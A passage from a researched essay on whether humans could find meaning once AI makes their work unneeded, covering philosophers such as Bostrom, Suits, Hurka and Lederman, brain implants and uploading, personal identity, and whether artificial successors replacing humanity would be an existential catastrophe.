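Alexander isn't very troubled by the last row, because most people don't revolutionize society today either. But a bus driver who gets forty people to work does something useful that nobody arranged for her benefit. In Bostrom's world, nobody would need even an ordinary contribution like hers.

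People who lived for thousands of years might also run out of things that interested them. Bostrom is unsure whether they would exhaust all possible art, but he points out that simpler pleasures remain enjoyable when repeated. For example, the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be no worse than one drunk a century earlier.

A life could be pleasant and varied without being meaningful. Hammerton describes Bostrom's reply to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, whose theory requires a meaningful life to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Nobody in deep utopia could meet this requirement, since everything good would happen anyway. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people could do better in deep utopia than they can now. He also offers his own theory, under which a meaningful life doesn't have to produce anything.

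Hammerton finds Bostrom's account plausible but incomplete. Bostrom doesn't defend his theory against its competitors, so someone who agrees with Metz has little reason to change her mind. He also suggests that rich experiences might make up for a lack of meaning, but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. For example, his book doesn't help us judge whether ten times as much joy would make up for having no chance to be useful.

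### Whether games would be enough

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people in utopia would mostly play games. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) defends the insect in Aesop's fable who plays all summer while the ants work. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes his argument that the ideal of prudent action, which includes most work, is "its own extinction". In his view, we give up leisure only to get something better, such as survival. If we could have everything good without giving anything up, we would have no reason to work, and the life we then led would be the purpose of all our earlier work.

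Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient means, such as carrying the ball there, and the players accept the rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, but he would be if someone gave him a machine and he continued by hand for the challenge.

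By this definition, a climb can't become worthless just because a machine could lift the climber to the top. The easier way up is what makes the obstacle unnecessary, and people already climb mountains that have cable cars. But suppose the climber is taking insulin to a hiker stranded at the summit. Before the machine existed, her climb was both difficult and useful. Now the machine can deliver the insulin in minutes, so her climb is still difficult but no longer useful. If she insists on carrying the insulin up herself, she is putting her hobby ahead of the hiker's life.

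In Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka explains why difficulty might be valuable in itself. Tying a shoelace is usually not an achievement, whereas building a successful business is, largely because it is harder. He illustrates this with a simple model in which each goal is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected goals are worth seven units. If four small goals serve two larger ones, which in turn serve a single final goal, the total is

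(4 × 1) + (2 × 3) + 7 = 17

The final goal can be trivial, because the extra value comes from how the steps fit together. A lift to the summit is worth one unit by this measure, because it achieves one goal with no steps.

Hurka nevertheless considers games a lesser good. Liberating a nation is a greater achievement than winning an equally difficult chess tournament, and not only because it benefits the nation. People in Suits's utopia could go through the motions of farming or medicine, but if pushing a button also produced the food and the cures, they would never actually feed or heal anyone. Hurka thinks such a world would lack an important good but might still be better overall than ours. This seems right, and it means games could replace the challenge of work but not its usefulness.

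John Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play rather than achievement. *Games and the Good Life* responds that neither view is exactly right. If Tasioulas is closer to the truth, machines threaten games even less, since children can play happily without achieving anything.

Alexander is less sure that sport would survive. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would lift in two years, and nobody would need to watch. If people had artificial bodies, the richest competitor might buy the best one. Sports could regulate bodies as they now regulate equipment. In some sailing classes, for example, all the boats are nearly identical. Perfect prediction seems worse for spectators than for the weightlifter, who would still have to lift the weight.

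Danger is harder to preserve. If a nanobot will always rescue a climber who falls, she isn't risking her life. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia doesn't apply, and Alexander asks what should happen if someone falls into a crevasse there and begs for help. Ignoring the person would be cruel, but always sending rescuers would remove the danger.

### Danaher's case for ending work

The philosopher John Danaher also favours games, but he starts from what is wrong with jobs. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always appreciate, and that society should hasten its end. But he believes that automating the rest of life threatens well-being and meaning. He explains in Futures Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?* that by calling humans obsolescent he means their activities will matter less, not that they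 will become extinct or irrelevant.

Danaher considers two responses. In his Cyborg Utopia, people combine themselves with technology. The Dublin Review of Books reports that he rejects this because it would make people too dependent on technology and would still require a life of work. He prefers a Virtual Utopia of games and virtual worlds.

Many people would agree with Danaher about their own jobs. In 2021 Luo Huazhong, a former factory worker in Sichuan who couldn't find a job that left him time for himself, published a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" that went viral among overworked young Chinese. But Luo objected to how much of his life a job took up. He could have had more free time and still been useful to someone, as volunteers on a lifeboat are. Danaher's argument is therefore a better case for abolishing employment than for a world where nobody can help anyone. His claim that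 people don't appreciate how bad work is for them is also hard to test, and the refugees in Bangladesh who chose unpaid work over money don't fit it well.

### Lederman on discovery and service

Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, feels dread about once a week at the thought that everyone may lose their job. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (Lederman, 2025), an essay for Aaronson's blog, he asks whether the dread is a sign that such a world would be worse.

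He begins with discovery, which his upbringing taught him to prize. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and was devastated to come second. Nobody can be the first to see a place or prove a theorem once someone else has done it. If machines discovered everything first, no human could live the life of a discoverer, which would be an irreparable loss if discovery were valuable in its own right.

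Lederman used to think that being the first to discover something was important in itself. He changed his mind by imagining that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. We wouldn't think any less of Fleming's life, because he still relieved a great deal of suffering and the alien didn't. Lederman concludes that what matters is what a discovery brings about, including the discoverer's joy and the understanding itself.

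The example depends on the alien keeping penicillin to itself. If it had left a supply in every hospital, Fleming's discovery would have saved nobody. A helpful superintelligence would share its cures, so the example gives little comfort to a medical researcher. She could accept not being first, but she would also lose the chance to cure anyone.

Lederman believes that service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs, is good in itself and that its end would be a real loss. But he disputes the view of "hardline pessimists" that nothing could make up for that loss.

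He takes the young Karl Marx as one of them. In notebooks from 1844, by Lederman's account, Marx held that people come to recognize themselves in others by producing what others need, and become fully self-conscious only through this recognition. If nobody needed anything, people could never fully realize their nature. Hurka describes another side of Marx, who expected people to still want to work after scarcity had ended and to produce things for the sake of producing them. This is hard to reconcile with the view in the notebooks. A carpenter who makes a chair for pleasure, where everyone already has better chairs, isn't meeting a need. She would get the recognition Marx described only if somebody wanted a chair made by her in particular.

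Lederman replies that it would be a strange narcissism to regret the end of other people's suffering because it "deprives you of the chance to be a hero". This is convincing about disease, since nobody should withhold a cure so that doctors can feel useful. It is less convincing about small needs, such as a meal or a torn coat, where leaving the work to a person does little harm. Lederman makes a similar point about child-rearing, where he suspects that the value of helping one another might outweigh doing the job worse than a robot would.

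To explain his dread, Lederman looks for losses that resemble the one he fears. He considers William Shanks, who in 1873 calculated π by hand to 707 digits, almost 200 of them wrong. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but doesn't grieve for calculation by hand. He finds a closer parallel in the Italian valley where his wife's parents live. Its dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts, and dried chestnuts boiled again with seasoning, because people there once depended on chestnuts for food. Young people no longer speak the dialects. The old people grieve over this, but they don't want to go back fifty years, to a time when they were less sure of having enough to eat.

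Lederman thinks a world without needed work could be better overall and still give people reason to grieve. It could offer love, friendship, new art, journeys to Mars and projects that people chose for themselves. People could also try to understand what a machine had already discovered, since some truths are worth understanding whoever discovered them. And they would still have what he calls the work of self-fashioning, or becoming the person one is, which no machine can take away.

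None of this comforts Lederman much. He was trained to produce knowledge, not just to acquire it. He also fears, like the writer Douglas Hofstadter, that even a gentle superintelligence would be incomprehensible. Today he understands enough of what leading scientists and artists do to feel part of a shared effort, and he doesn't expect to feel that about the projects of machines. Games and friends would not replace that feeling. He ends by accepting that the dread will stay, and he feels lucky to live while there is still so much suffering and sickness for people to do something about. In *Human life in a post AGI world*, Cowen expects the stakes to be so high for the foreseeable future that people will suffer from too much meaning. But Cowen is describing the transition, and Lederman is mostly worried about what comes after it.

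The comparison with the dialects explains how someone can dread a change that is for the best. But the young people who left the valley found jobs elsewhere, so they replaced one way of being useful with another. The comparison can't show that people would adapt as well if they gave up being useful altogether.

### Whether anything could replace being needed

Some people think nothing could replace needed work as a source of purpose. In a reader comment on Lederman's essay, Jason Polak called a world without it "a dreadful dystopia in every sense of the word". He thinks most people, unlike academics, can't find meaning without goals that go beyond games. IAI's *Can Artificial Intelligence Give Our Lives Meaning?* similarly says that a life of hobbies and entertainment "does not seem worthwhile".

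Lederman answered that academics may have more trouble than others, because they love their jobs. Another reader, Hyman Rosen, had been retired for over four years and was happy with films, books and video games. Rosen is only one person, and retired people generally live among others who still work, but his comment is some evidence that not everyone needs to be useful.

"Irreplaceable" can also mean two things. A widower may feel that nothing could replace his wife, because nobody else is her, and still have a good life with his children. Being needed may be irreplaceable in this sense, which is close to what Lederman and Hurka accept. The stronger claim is that no amount of other goods could make a life without being needed worth living. This is hard to defend, because many people who are severely disabled and depend on others for nearly everything clearly have lives worth living. It would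 be strange to say that their lives are worth living only because someone happens to need them.

### Hunters, farmers and aristocrats

Technology leaders often answer worries about lost purpose with history. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that hunter-gatherers might have expected life without hunting to be meaningless. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), he added that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem much bothered by it. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago who would think that many of us have "fake jobs" and play games to entertain ourselves. Altman hopes that future jobs will look just as fake to us, and has no doubt that they will feel important to the people doing them.

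These comparisons show that people are bad at predicting what their descendants will find meaningful. But they tell us little about how people would live if nobody needed their work, because in each case people still needed each other's work. When hunting declined, they needed farmers, and when farming required fewer workers, they needed factory workers and nurses.

Altman's comparison also depends on whether the farmer is right that our jobs are games. If he is wrong, because nurses and electricians do useful work that he doesn't understand, then our sense of purpose comes from being needed and is no evidence about people who aren't needed. If he is right, we already get a sense of purpose from games, which supports Altman. Futurism's *Altman Reality* reports that Altman later called farming "real work" because it keeps people alive, and conceded that our jobs may be less real. But most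 people with such jobs still believe that they are useful, whereas people in Bostrom's world would know that they weren't.

Amodei has since given a good reason to doubt his own comparison. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that AI, unlike farm machinery, will also be good at whatever new jobs appear and will eventually be able to do everything. Yet in the same essay he calls human purpose "a matter of attitude" and wants society to stop linking self-worth to economic value. He may be right that purpose doesn't require being the best at anything, but the hunters' descendants didn't have to break that link, because they found other ways to be useful.

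Asterisk's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* offers a closer comparison with eighteenth-century European aristocrats, who were rich, didn't work for pay and didn't regard work as a source of meaning. At court, they obtained land and lucrative positions through their connections. Their example is evidence that people can fill their lives with relationships. However, some had real duties, such as governing, and all of them ranked above nearly everyone else, which can't be true of a whole population.

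### Purposes tied to a particular person

A machine can take over a purpose if only the result matters. A patient with a broken arm wants it to heal, and doesn't much care who sets it. Other purposes require a particular person to act. Only the person who made a promise can keep it, and only a woman's friends can give her their friendship. Bostrom suggests some purposes of this kind, including the handmade gift and what Arena Magazine calls the "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs you personally.

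Suppose a woman promised her dying brother that his daughter would learn to swim, and a machine can now teach the girl faster and more safely than she can. She can keep that promise by letting the machine do it. But if she promised to teach the girl herself, her effort is still needed, however well the machine teaches. Once everyone knows that machines teach better, a dying father has less reason to ask for such a promise, though he might still ask because he wants his sister and daughter to spend time together.

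For a stricter test involving friendship, we can imagine that a machine secretly replaces a woman's oldest friend. It has his face, memories and jokes, and she never finds out. Most people would still say that something terrible had happened to her, because she cared about her friend and not only about the pleasure of his company. If they are right, even a perfect copy is no substitute for a friend.

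The more realistic danger is that she knowingly chooses a machine. Amodei writes that many people find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist, and that his sister, during a difficult pregnancy, found that Claude had a better bedside manner than her doctors. A friend whose main contribution was good advice could therefore lose his role without anyone impersonating him. He would keep it only if she wanted to hear from him in particular, even when his advice was worse. Likewise, the father would keep his role in the bedtime story only if his daughter wanted him in particular, though she might well want both him and the nanny.

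Friends could also create needs on purpose, like the friend in the table who pledges to be sad unless someone succeeds. Alexander finds this gimmicky and prefers the example of a team whose community cares about the World Cup. The supporters' happiness also depends on what the players do, but because they love the team, not because they want to give the players something to do. A player who discovered that his supporters had taken up football out of pity for him would probably feel less needed.

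The dead are a more reliable source of purpose in one respect, because a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her can no longer change her mind and ask a machine to do it instead. But remembering her might take only an hour a year. Purposes tied to particular people are real, but they may fill only a small part of a life that now includes forty hours of work a week.

They would also be unevenly distributed. Today, a night nurse with no family and few friends can still matter a great deal to the strangers on her ward. If machines cared for the patients better, she would depend on people who wanted her in particular, and she might not have any. Someone with a large family and many old friends would hardly notice the change.

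### What imagined worlds can show

The economist Robin Hanson, writing on his blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that people like us would stay rich, peaceful and in control of such a world for long. He also doubts that whoever lived there would share Bostrom's values, which he considers typical of left-wing academics in rich Western countries. Bostrom has little to say about honour, for instance, or about having as many descendants as there are stars. Hanson compares Bostrom to people in the Soviet Union who expected advanced aliens to be communists.

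This is a serious objection to *Deep Utopia* as a forecast. It matters less for Bostrom's other aim, which is to use imagined extreme conditions to separate values that ordinarily occur together, much as physicists use a particle accelerator. A mountain rescuer does something both difficult and useful, and may never have asked which of these she cares about. Imagining a machine that delivers the insulin lets her find out, and what she learns is true of her values now, regardless of what people want in a thousand years.

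One clear example can also refute a general claim. Anyone who believes that an activity is pointless once a machine does it better has to explain why people still climb mountains and play chess. But we can't use examples like this to judge whether a whole imagined world would be better than ours, because nobody can imagine enough of it. After finishing the book, Alexander wasn't sure he could write a story about people in deep utopia whose lives readers would recognize as happy and meaningful. That might be because such lives would be empty, or because good stories need trouble, since readers enjoy novels about wars they would hate to live through.

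People may also fail to imagine the world a thought experiment describes. Bostrom stipulates that everyone is safe and well provided for, but his readers have grown up in a world where people whom nobody needs are often neglected. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that being needed protects people from their own governments, some of the dread of uselessness may be a sensible fear of losing that protection. That part of the dread would then be a poor guide to a world where everyone was safe.

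Intuitions about promises and friends are more trustworthy because they don't require us to imagine another world. If a woman promises to come to her sister's wedding and sends a more charming colleague instead, she has broken her promise, even if all the other guests prefer the colleague.

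## Philosophical arguments about changing humans to keep pace with machines

Someone who wants to stay useful for more than handmade gifts and promises to particular people could try to become as capable as the machines. The proposed methods include drugs, genetic changes, implants that connect the brain to a computer, and uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer.

### The case for merging

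The futurist Ray Kurzweil did much to popularize the idea. According to Fortune (2026), his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045.

Altman argues in *The Merge* (2017) that if two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will fight, so he would rather have everyone on one team. He called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". Without one, humanity might become the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. TechRadar quotes him in 2025 as writing that "the merge happens slowly", though in May 2026, according to The Nation (2026), he described OpenAI's aim more modestly as building tools to "augment and elevate people".

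Altman defines merging broadly, to include both electrodes in the brain and everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought the process had already begun because phones already direct people's behavior. But a person who befriends a chatbot still has the same brain, so this kind of merging does little to help them keep up with machines. The argument from conflict also has a gap, because joining a machine to a person doesn't give the machine that person's goals, and people who refused to merge would face a stronger rival than before.

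Elon Musk's reasoning is more directly about competition. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, summarize it as the claim that AI will make humans obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. They add that the details of how this would happen are much less clear.

Bostrom would have a reason to change even without machines to compete with. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) counts a being as posthuman if its general capacity to stay healthy, to think or to feel is far beyond any present human's. One such capacity is enough, so a woman who was still fit at 300 would be posthuman even if her mind were ordinary. Bostrom thinks most people want more of these capacities than they admit. In one survey he cites, only 27% said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said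 living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up alcohol.

Bostrom compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and a sea, and suggests that so much land probably contains something valuable. The land probably contains swamps too, and Bostrom likewise accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched. He claims only that some would be very good, and that most people alive now could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He sets aside cost, risk and the effects on society. His argument gives people a reason to explore posthuman life, which they could do slowly, but it doesn't address keeping up with anyone.

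### What implants can do in 2026

Editing the genes of embryos would not make today's adults cleverer, and children with edited genes would take about twenty years to grow up. Drugs work faster, but the ones people now take to concentrate have modest effects on healthy adults at best. That leaves implants as the method with the most recent progress.

Neuralink, Musk's implant company, had 21 trial participants in January, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Seven of its patients had their operations in London in late 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. By November the company counted more than 30. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that American regulators have now approved its first pivotal trial, the kind of study a company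 needs before applying to sell a device. The implant is still experimental and is meant for people with paralysis. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* describes enhancement as a medium- or long-term objective for companies such as Neuralink.

The most detailed record of daily use, from a different device, is *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026). It followed a 45-year-old man whose ALS had paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech, and software turns the activity there into text when he tries to speak. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, produced almost two million words and kept a full-time job. By his own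 strict rating, the software got 53% of his sentences exactly right, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly correct.

Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a third system, which reads attempted finger movements. The faster of its two users typed 22 words a minute.

The table converts words into bits so that these speeds can be compared, using a common estimate of one bit per letter and five letters per word. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, so 10 bits a second is like choosing one of 1,024 options every second. The comparison is rough because the cursor figures come from different tests.

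| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by attempted finger movements | 22 | 1.8 |
| Moving a cursor, the man with ALS | | 2.9 |
| Typing with Neuralink | 40 | 3.3 |
| Attempted speech, the man with ALS | 56 | 4.7 |
| Using an ordinary mouse, without paralysis | | 8–10 |
| Moving a cursor, a fast Neuralink user | | Over 10 |
| Neuralink's goal for speech | 140 | 12 |

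The best implants have let paralysed people control a computer about as well as someone using a mouse, and Neuralink's goal for speech is only the speed of normal conversation.

Brain implants may not let people communicate with machines much faster. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion. They don't know why the rate is so low. If it reflects how fast people think, a better connection won't raise it. Meister told Scientific American that an implant would let Elon Musk communicate with a computer no faster than a telephone would.

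Even Angle, whose company Paradromics makes implants, accepts much of this. He agrees in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that perception and behaviour seem to stay below 50 bits a second. Paradromics advertises over 200 bits a second in *Think Fast*, but that is how much information its device can transfer on the company's own benchmark. It doesn't measure how quickly a person can decide what to say.

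Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of a skilled Rubik's cube solver, who makes only a few decisions a second while her trained fingers, spinal cord and sense of touch handle the rest. An implant could bypass her fingers, but it wouldn't make her next decision come any sooner. An implant might also pick up a user's words that she had considered and rejected, and she would have to take time to confirm which ones she meant. Jiang leaves open whether some faster stream of thought exists, because all the measurements so far come from people acting through ordinary bodies.

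If human thinking is too slow, people who want to keep pace with machines have to change how their minds work. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) concludes that to match machines in the long run, "we will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely".

### Whether the same person survives

Suppose a physician takes this advice. Every month, surgeons replace 1% of her neurons with artificial parts that do exactly what the old ones did. After a hundred months, she has an entirely artificial brain in her old body, and none of her patients has noticed a difference. A machine then reads the complete pattern of her brain and builds a second body and brain to match. A second physician wakes up, remembers the same childhood and reaches for the same car keys, while the first is still in the next room.

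On the bodily view of personal identity, a person is a living human animal and survives as long as the animal does. One month of replacement plainly doesn't kill her, but people who hold this view could disagree about whether she survives a hundred. If the new parts have become parts of the animal, as an artificial hip arguably does, she is still there. If survival requires her living brain, she died at some point, though nobody can say when. The second physician is an easier case, because she has a different body and is therefore someone else.

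On the psychological view, a later person is the same as an earlier one if the right chain of memories, intentions and character connects them. Replacement leaves this chain intact, so the physician survives all hundred months. But the copy has an equally good chain back to the same childhood. They can't both be her, because they are two separate people who could live in different countries. The usual fix is to say that a person survives only as her closest continuer, which here is presumably the one whose brain carried on without a break.

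This repair has the strange consequence that whether the woman in the new body is the physician depends on what happened to somebody else in the next room. If the machine had destroyed the first brain while reading it, the copy would have been the closest continuer and would therefore have been the physician.

Derek Parfit thought such puzzles rest on a mistake. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that once we know what happened to the body, the memories and the intentions, there is no further fact about whether the person is still there. Asking in month 50 whether the patient is still the physician is like asking whether a chess club is the same club after half its members have left and the rest have moved to a new hall. We could answer yes or no without being wrong about anything that happened.

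In Parfit's view, the psychological connection is what the first physician has reason to care about, and the copy has it. If she then died, having the copy live on would be about as good for her as ordinary survival. Parfit admitted that he found this hard to keep believing. The physician would probably find it even harder if someone proposed switching off her brain because the copy was doing well.

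Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing types from tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token of it. He argues that uploading loses the token but saves the type, and that this may be a worthwhile trade. It certainly would be for a novel, since readers rarely care which copy they have, but most people care which token of a friend they have and would object to a secret replacement.

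### Replacing a brain gradually

Chalmers is more confident about gradual uploading than about destructive uploading. In destructive uploading, IEET explains, technicians might freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer and build a working model from the resulting map. For gradual uploading, he argues that the physician in month 1 is the same person as before the first operation, the physician in month 2 is the same person as in month 1, and so on up to month 100.

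Arguments of this form can fail because small changes add up. Losing one hair never makes a man bald, but losing all of them does. The schedule also seems to matter more than it should. If a hundred steps a month apart preserve the physician, it is hard to see why the same steps a second apart would not, and at that speed the procedure is close to destroying her brain and switching on a replacement. So either destructive uploading is safer than it looks, or gradual uploading is more dangerous than it looks.

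The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in Nautilus that if AI cannot be conscious, someone who replaced the parts of her brain responsible for consciousness with microchips would end her life as a conscious being. What remained would be what philosophers call a "zombie", which would behave like her but feel nothing. Her friends could not tell, because it would say it felt fine.

Chalmers replies by supposing that the physician's experience faded as the surgeons worked. Since every new part does what the old one did, she would go on describing the bright red of a rose while seeing almost no colour. He finds it implausible that she could be so wrong about her own experience without being confused or ill in any other way. I think this is a good reason to expect consciousness to survive, but not proof, because people with brain damage are sometimes badly wrong about what they can see.

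Schneider also warns that even if the chips were conscious, a person might change so much that she became someone else. In an earlier article, quoted by The Next Web (2019), Schneider wrote that as people added chips "there will be a point at which you end your life". Chalmers's reply doesn't address this warning, because it depends on the new parts doing exactly what the old ones did. Such parts would make a physician no better at diagnosis. To keep pace with machines, she would need parts that do something different, and each improvement would take her further from exact replacement, the case in which her survival is easiest to defend.

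### Growing up

Bostrom accepts that a person could lose her identity by changing in the wrong way. His example is Joe Bloggs, who might admit that Joseph Haydn had the better life but could not become Haydn without losing all his own memories and goals. Someone becoming posthuman could keep hers. Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest if she:

- changes gradually and chooses each step freely
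- gains new abilities without losing the use of her old ones
- keeps her memories and many of her basic desires
- keeps many of her relationships
- can see the change as part of her own life story

He doesn't regard all of these as necessary. People survive migration and religious conversion, which fail some of them.

Bostrom's main argument compares becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult has far greater mental powers than she had as a baby, and remembers nothing of that time. If that much change doesn't end a person, becoming posthuman needn't either. If it does end a person in some strict sense, losing one's identity in that sense isn't bad, because nobody thinks it's bad for a child to grow up. Bostrom uses the same comparison against Walter Glannon, who argued that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years because memories and plans don't extend that far.

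The comparison is persuasive about survival but less so about whether the change would be good for the person, because a baby, unlike an adult, has hardly any plans or attachments to lose. Parents also know from experience what adulthood is like when they help a child towards it, but nobody could guide the first posthuman from experience.

### Surviving without what one valued

The philosopher Nicholas Agar's objection centres on this second point. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues against radical enhancement, meaning improvement far beyond what is now possible for humans, partly because many experiences are valuable to people *as humans*. A being with very different abilities might have no reason to value them, so someone could survive enhancement and still lose what made her life worth living to her.

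Suppose the physician and her husband have done a crossword together every Sunday for thirty years. After her enhancement, she solves it at a glance and can predict most of what he will say. She remembers all those Sundays, so on the psychological view she is the same person, but she no longer enjoys doing the crossword with him. She may tell him sincerely that she doesn't miss it, but that is little comfort to him, and it wouldn't have reassured her much before the operation either.

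Bostrom considered a similar objection two years earlier. It holds that what is good for a being depends on its way of life, so a human would benefit no more from becoming posthuman than a clover would from becoming a rhododendron. He replies that part of this objection just repeats the worry about identity, since the clover would cease to exist. He also argues that posthumans could keep most of their personal commitments, often better than before. The physician, for example, could nurse her husband through any illness and never forget his birthday. Bostrom makes an exception for someone like Mr Bloggs, if Bloggs is devoted to a wife whose main wish is that he stay human.

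This works for commitments to do something for someone, but less well for pleasures that two people share because they are roughly equals. In Bostrom's own story of an early enhancement, for example, the enhanced person stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, and finds new friends for more significant conversations. Bostrom writes that life has improved "by any reasonable criteria", but the old friends might disagree.

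Still, Agar's objection can't count against every change in what people value. A teenager may be horrified to learn that he will one day enjoy gardening, but he would be wrong to prevent it. Agar himself accepts moderate enhancement. The physician would be in a better position if she could change a little, see how her Sundays had changed, and then stop or go back.

Competition makes the slow, voluntary change that Bostrom describes difficult. If machines improve every few months, someone who stops to reconsider falls behind, and someone who will lose her job unless she upgrades isn't choosing very freely. Erler and Müller note that pressure to use implants could be especially strong in the armed forces, where people have to obey orders. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* proposes halting implants without a medical purpose until researchers properly understand their effects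 on the mind. A halt would give people time, but it would also leave them behind the machines. Bostrom's kind of change is therefore easiest to defend when people aren't trying to keep up.

### When the human is the slowest part

Suppose the physician keeps her own brain and connects it to a diagnostic machine. The machine takes one second to reach a diagnosis, and she takes 60 seconds to think it over, so together they finish a case in 61 seconds. In that time the machine could have handled 61 cases alone.

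If the machine becomes ten times as fast, the pair still needs 60.1 seconds for each case, and the machine alone could handle 601 cases in that time. If surgeons make her think ten times as fast too, the pair needs only 6.1 seconds, but that is again 61 times as long as the machine needs alone. She has to improve as quickly as the machine does just to stop the gap from growing.

She could avoid slowing the machine down by doing something else while it works, like the radiologist who wrote letters while a machine read scans. But a person and a machine can divide work this way without an implant.

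A clinic might accept the delay if she caught mistakes that the machine missed. But human help can lose its value as machines improve, as it largely has in chess. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that was also open to grandmasters with computers, because they were so good at deciding when to trust which program. Today's programs are so strong that a human partner adds little and may make the play worse. By definition, a superintelligence would be better than the physician at noticing mistakes, including its own.

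Whether merging preserves a human role therefore depends on whether the person contributes to the work or the machine does it for her. Erler and Müller distinguish enhancements, which change how a person functions, from tools such as calculators, which do the task for her. If an implant let the physician remember 10,000 earlier patients and she used those memories to judge the case in front of her, she would be contributing. If the implant sent her the finished diagnosis, it would be a tool like the calculator.

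She might not be able to tell which kind she had, because a diagnosis the machine sent her as a sudden hunch could feel just like her own insight. A more reliable test would be to disconnect her, or connect a different physician, and see whether the diagnoses get worse. If they don't, the machine is doing the diagnostic work.

Some philosophers would object that the machine has become part of her mind, much as a notebook might be part of the mind of someone with a poor memory, so its diagnoses would be hers. That may be a reasonable way to use the word "mind", but it wouldn't affect the clinic's decision, which would still depend on what the clinic gains by waiting 60 seconds for the biological part.

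A person who merged with a machine but added nothing to its work could still have a good life. She might enjoy following its reasoning, and she might receive the income from its work if the law treated it as part of her. But she would depend on her implant and have little bargaining power, because it could do the same work without her, and she would be no more needed than the people in Bostrom's utopia.

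She could escape this position by replacing her remaining neurons with faster parts until nothing slowed the machine down. The resulting physician would contribute as much as any machine, but the clinic would have no reason to prefer her to an artificial mind that had never been human. Parfit would say that the old physician survives to the extent that the faster parts preserved her memory and character.

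## Moral arguments about whether artificial successors could take humanity's place

People disagree about whether it would be a loss if artificial minds replaced all humans, and much of the disagreement is about whose wellbeing they consider when judging the future. A clinic that only wants correct diagnoses has no reason to care whether the mind that made them was ever human, but people deciding what future to hope for may well have a reason to care whether the minds in it are human.

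### What the definitions of catastrophe protect

Suppose humans die out peacefully. Over three centuries, people freely choose to have fewer and fewer children, and the last human dies at 94 among artificial friends. The artificial minds who remain are flourishing. Would this be an existential catastrophe?

Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk covers the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Minds that people built on Earth would also originate on Earth, so by this wording their replacing humanity need not be an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Bostrom's reason for the wording, which is that the biological concept of a species may not track what we have reason to value. But his example is of humans who evolve or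 modify themselves until they can no longer interbreed with us, and applying his reason to minds that were never human is a further step.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Despite its reference to humanity, this definition doesn't rule out peaceful replacement by artificial successors, as long as they are moral agents. Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to, and explains that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons.

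The verdicts come apart when the details of the case change.

| Who remains after the last human | Bostrom (2013) | Ord (2020) | A definition that protects only *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy artificial minds that respond to moral reasons | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Happy artificial minds that ignore moral reasons | Probably no catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
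| Artificial minds that follow moral arguments but feel nothing | Depends on whether a future without experience can be desirable | Depends on whether they can still do any good | Catastrophe |
| An unrelated intelligent species that evolves on Earth later | Arguably no catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

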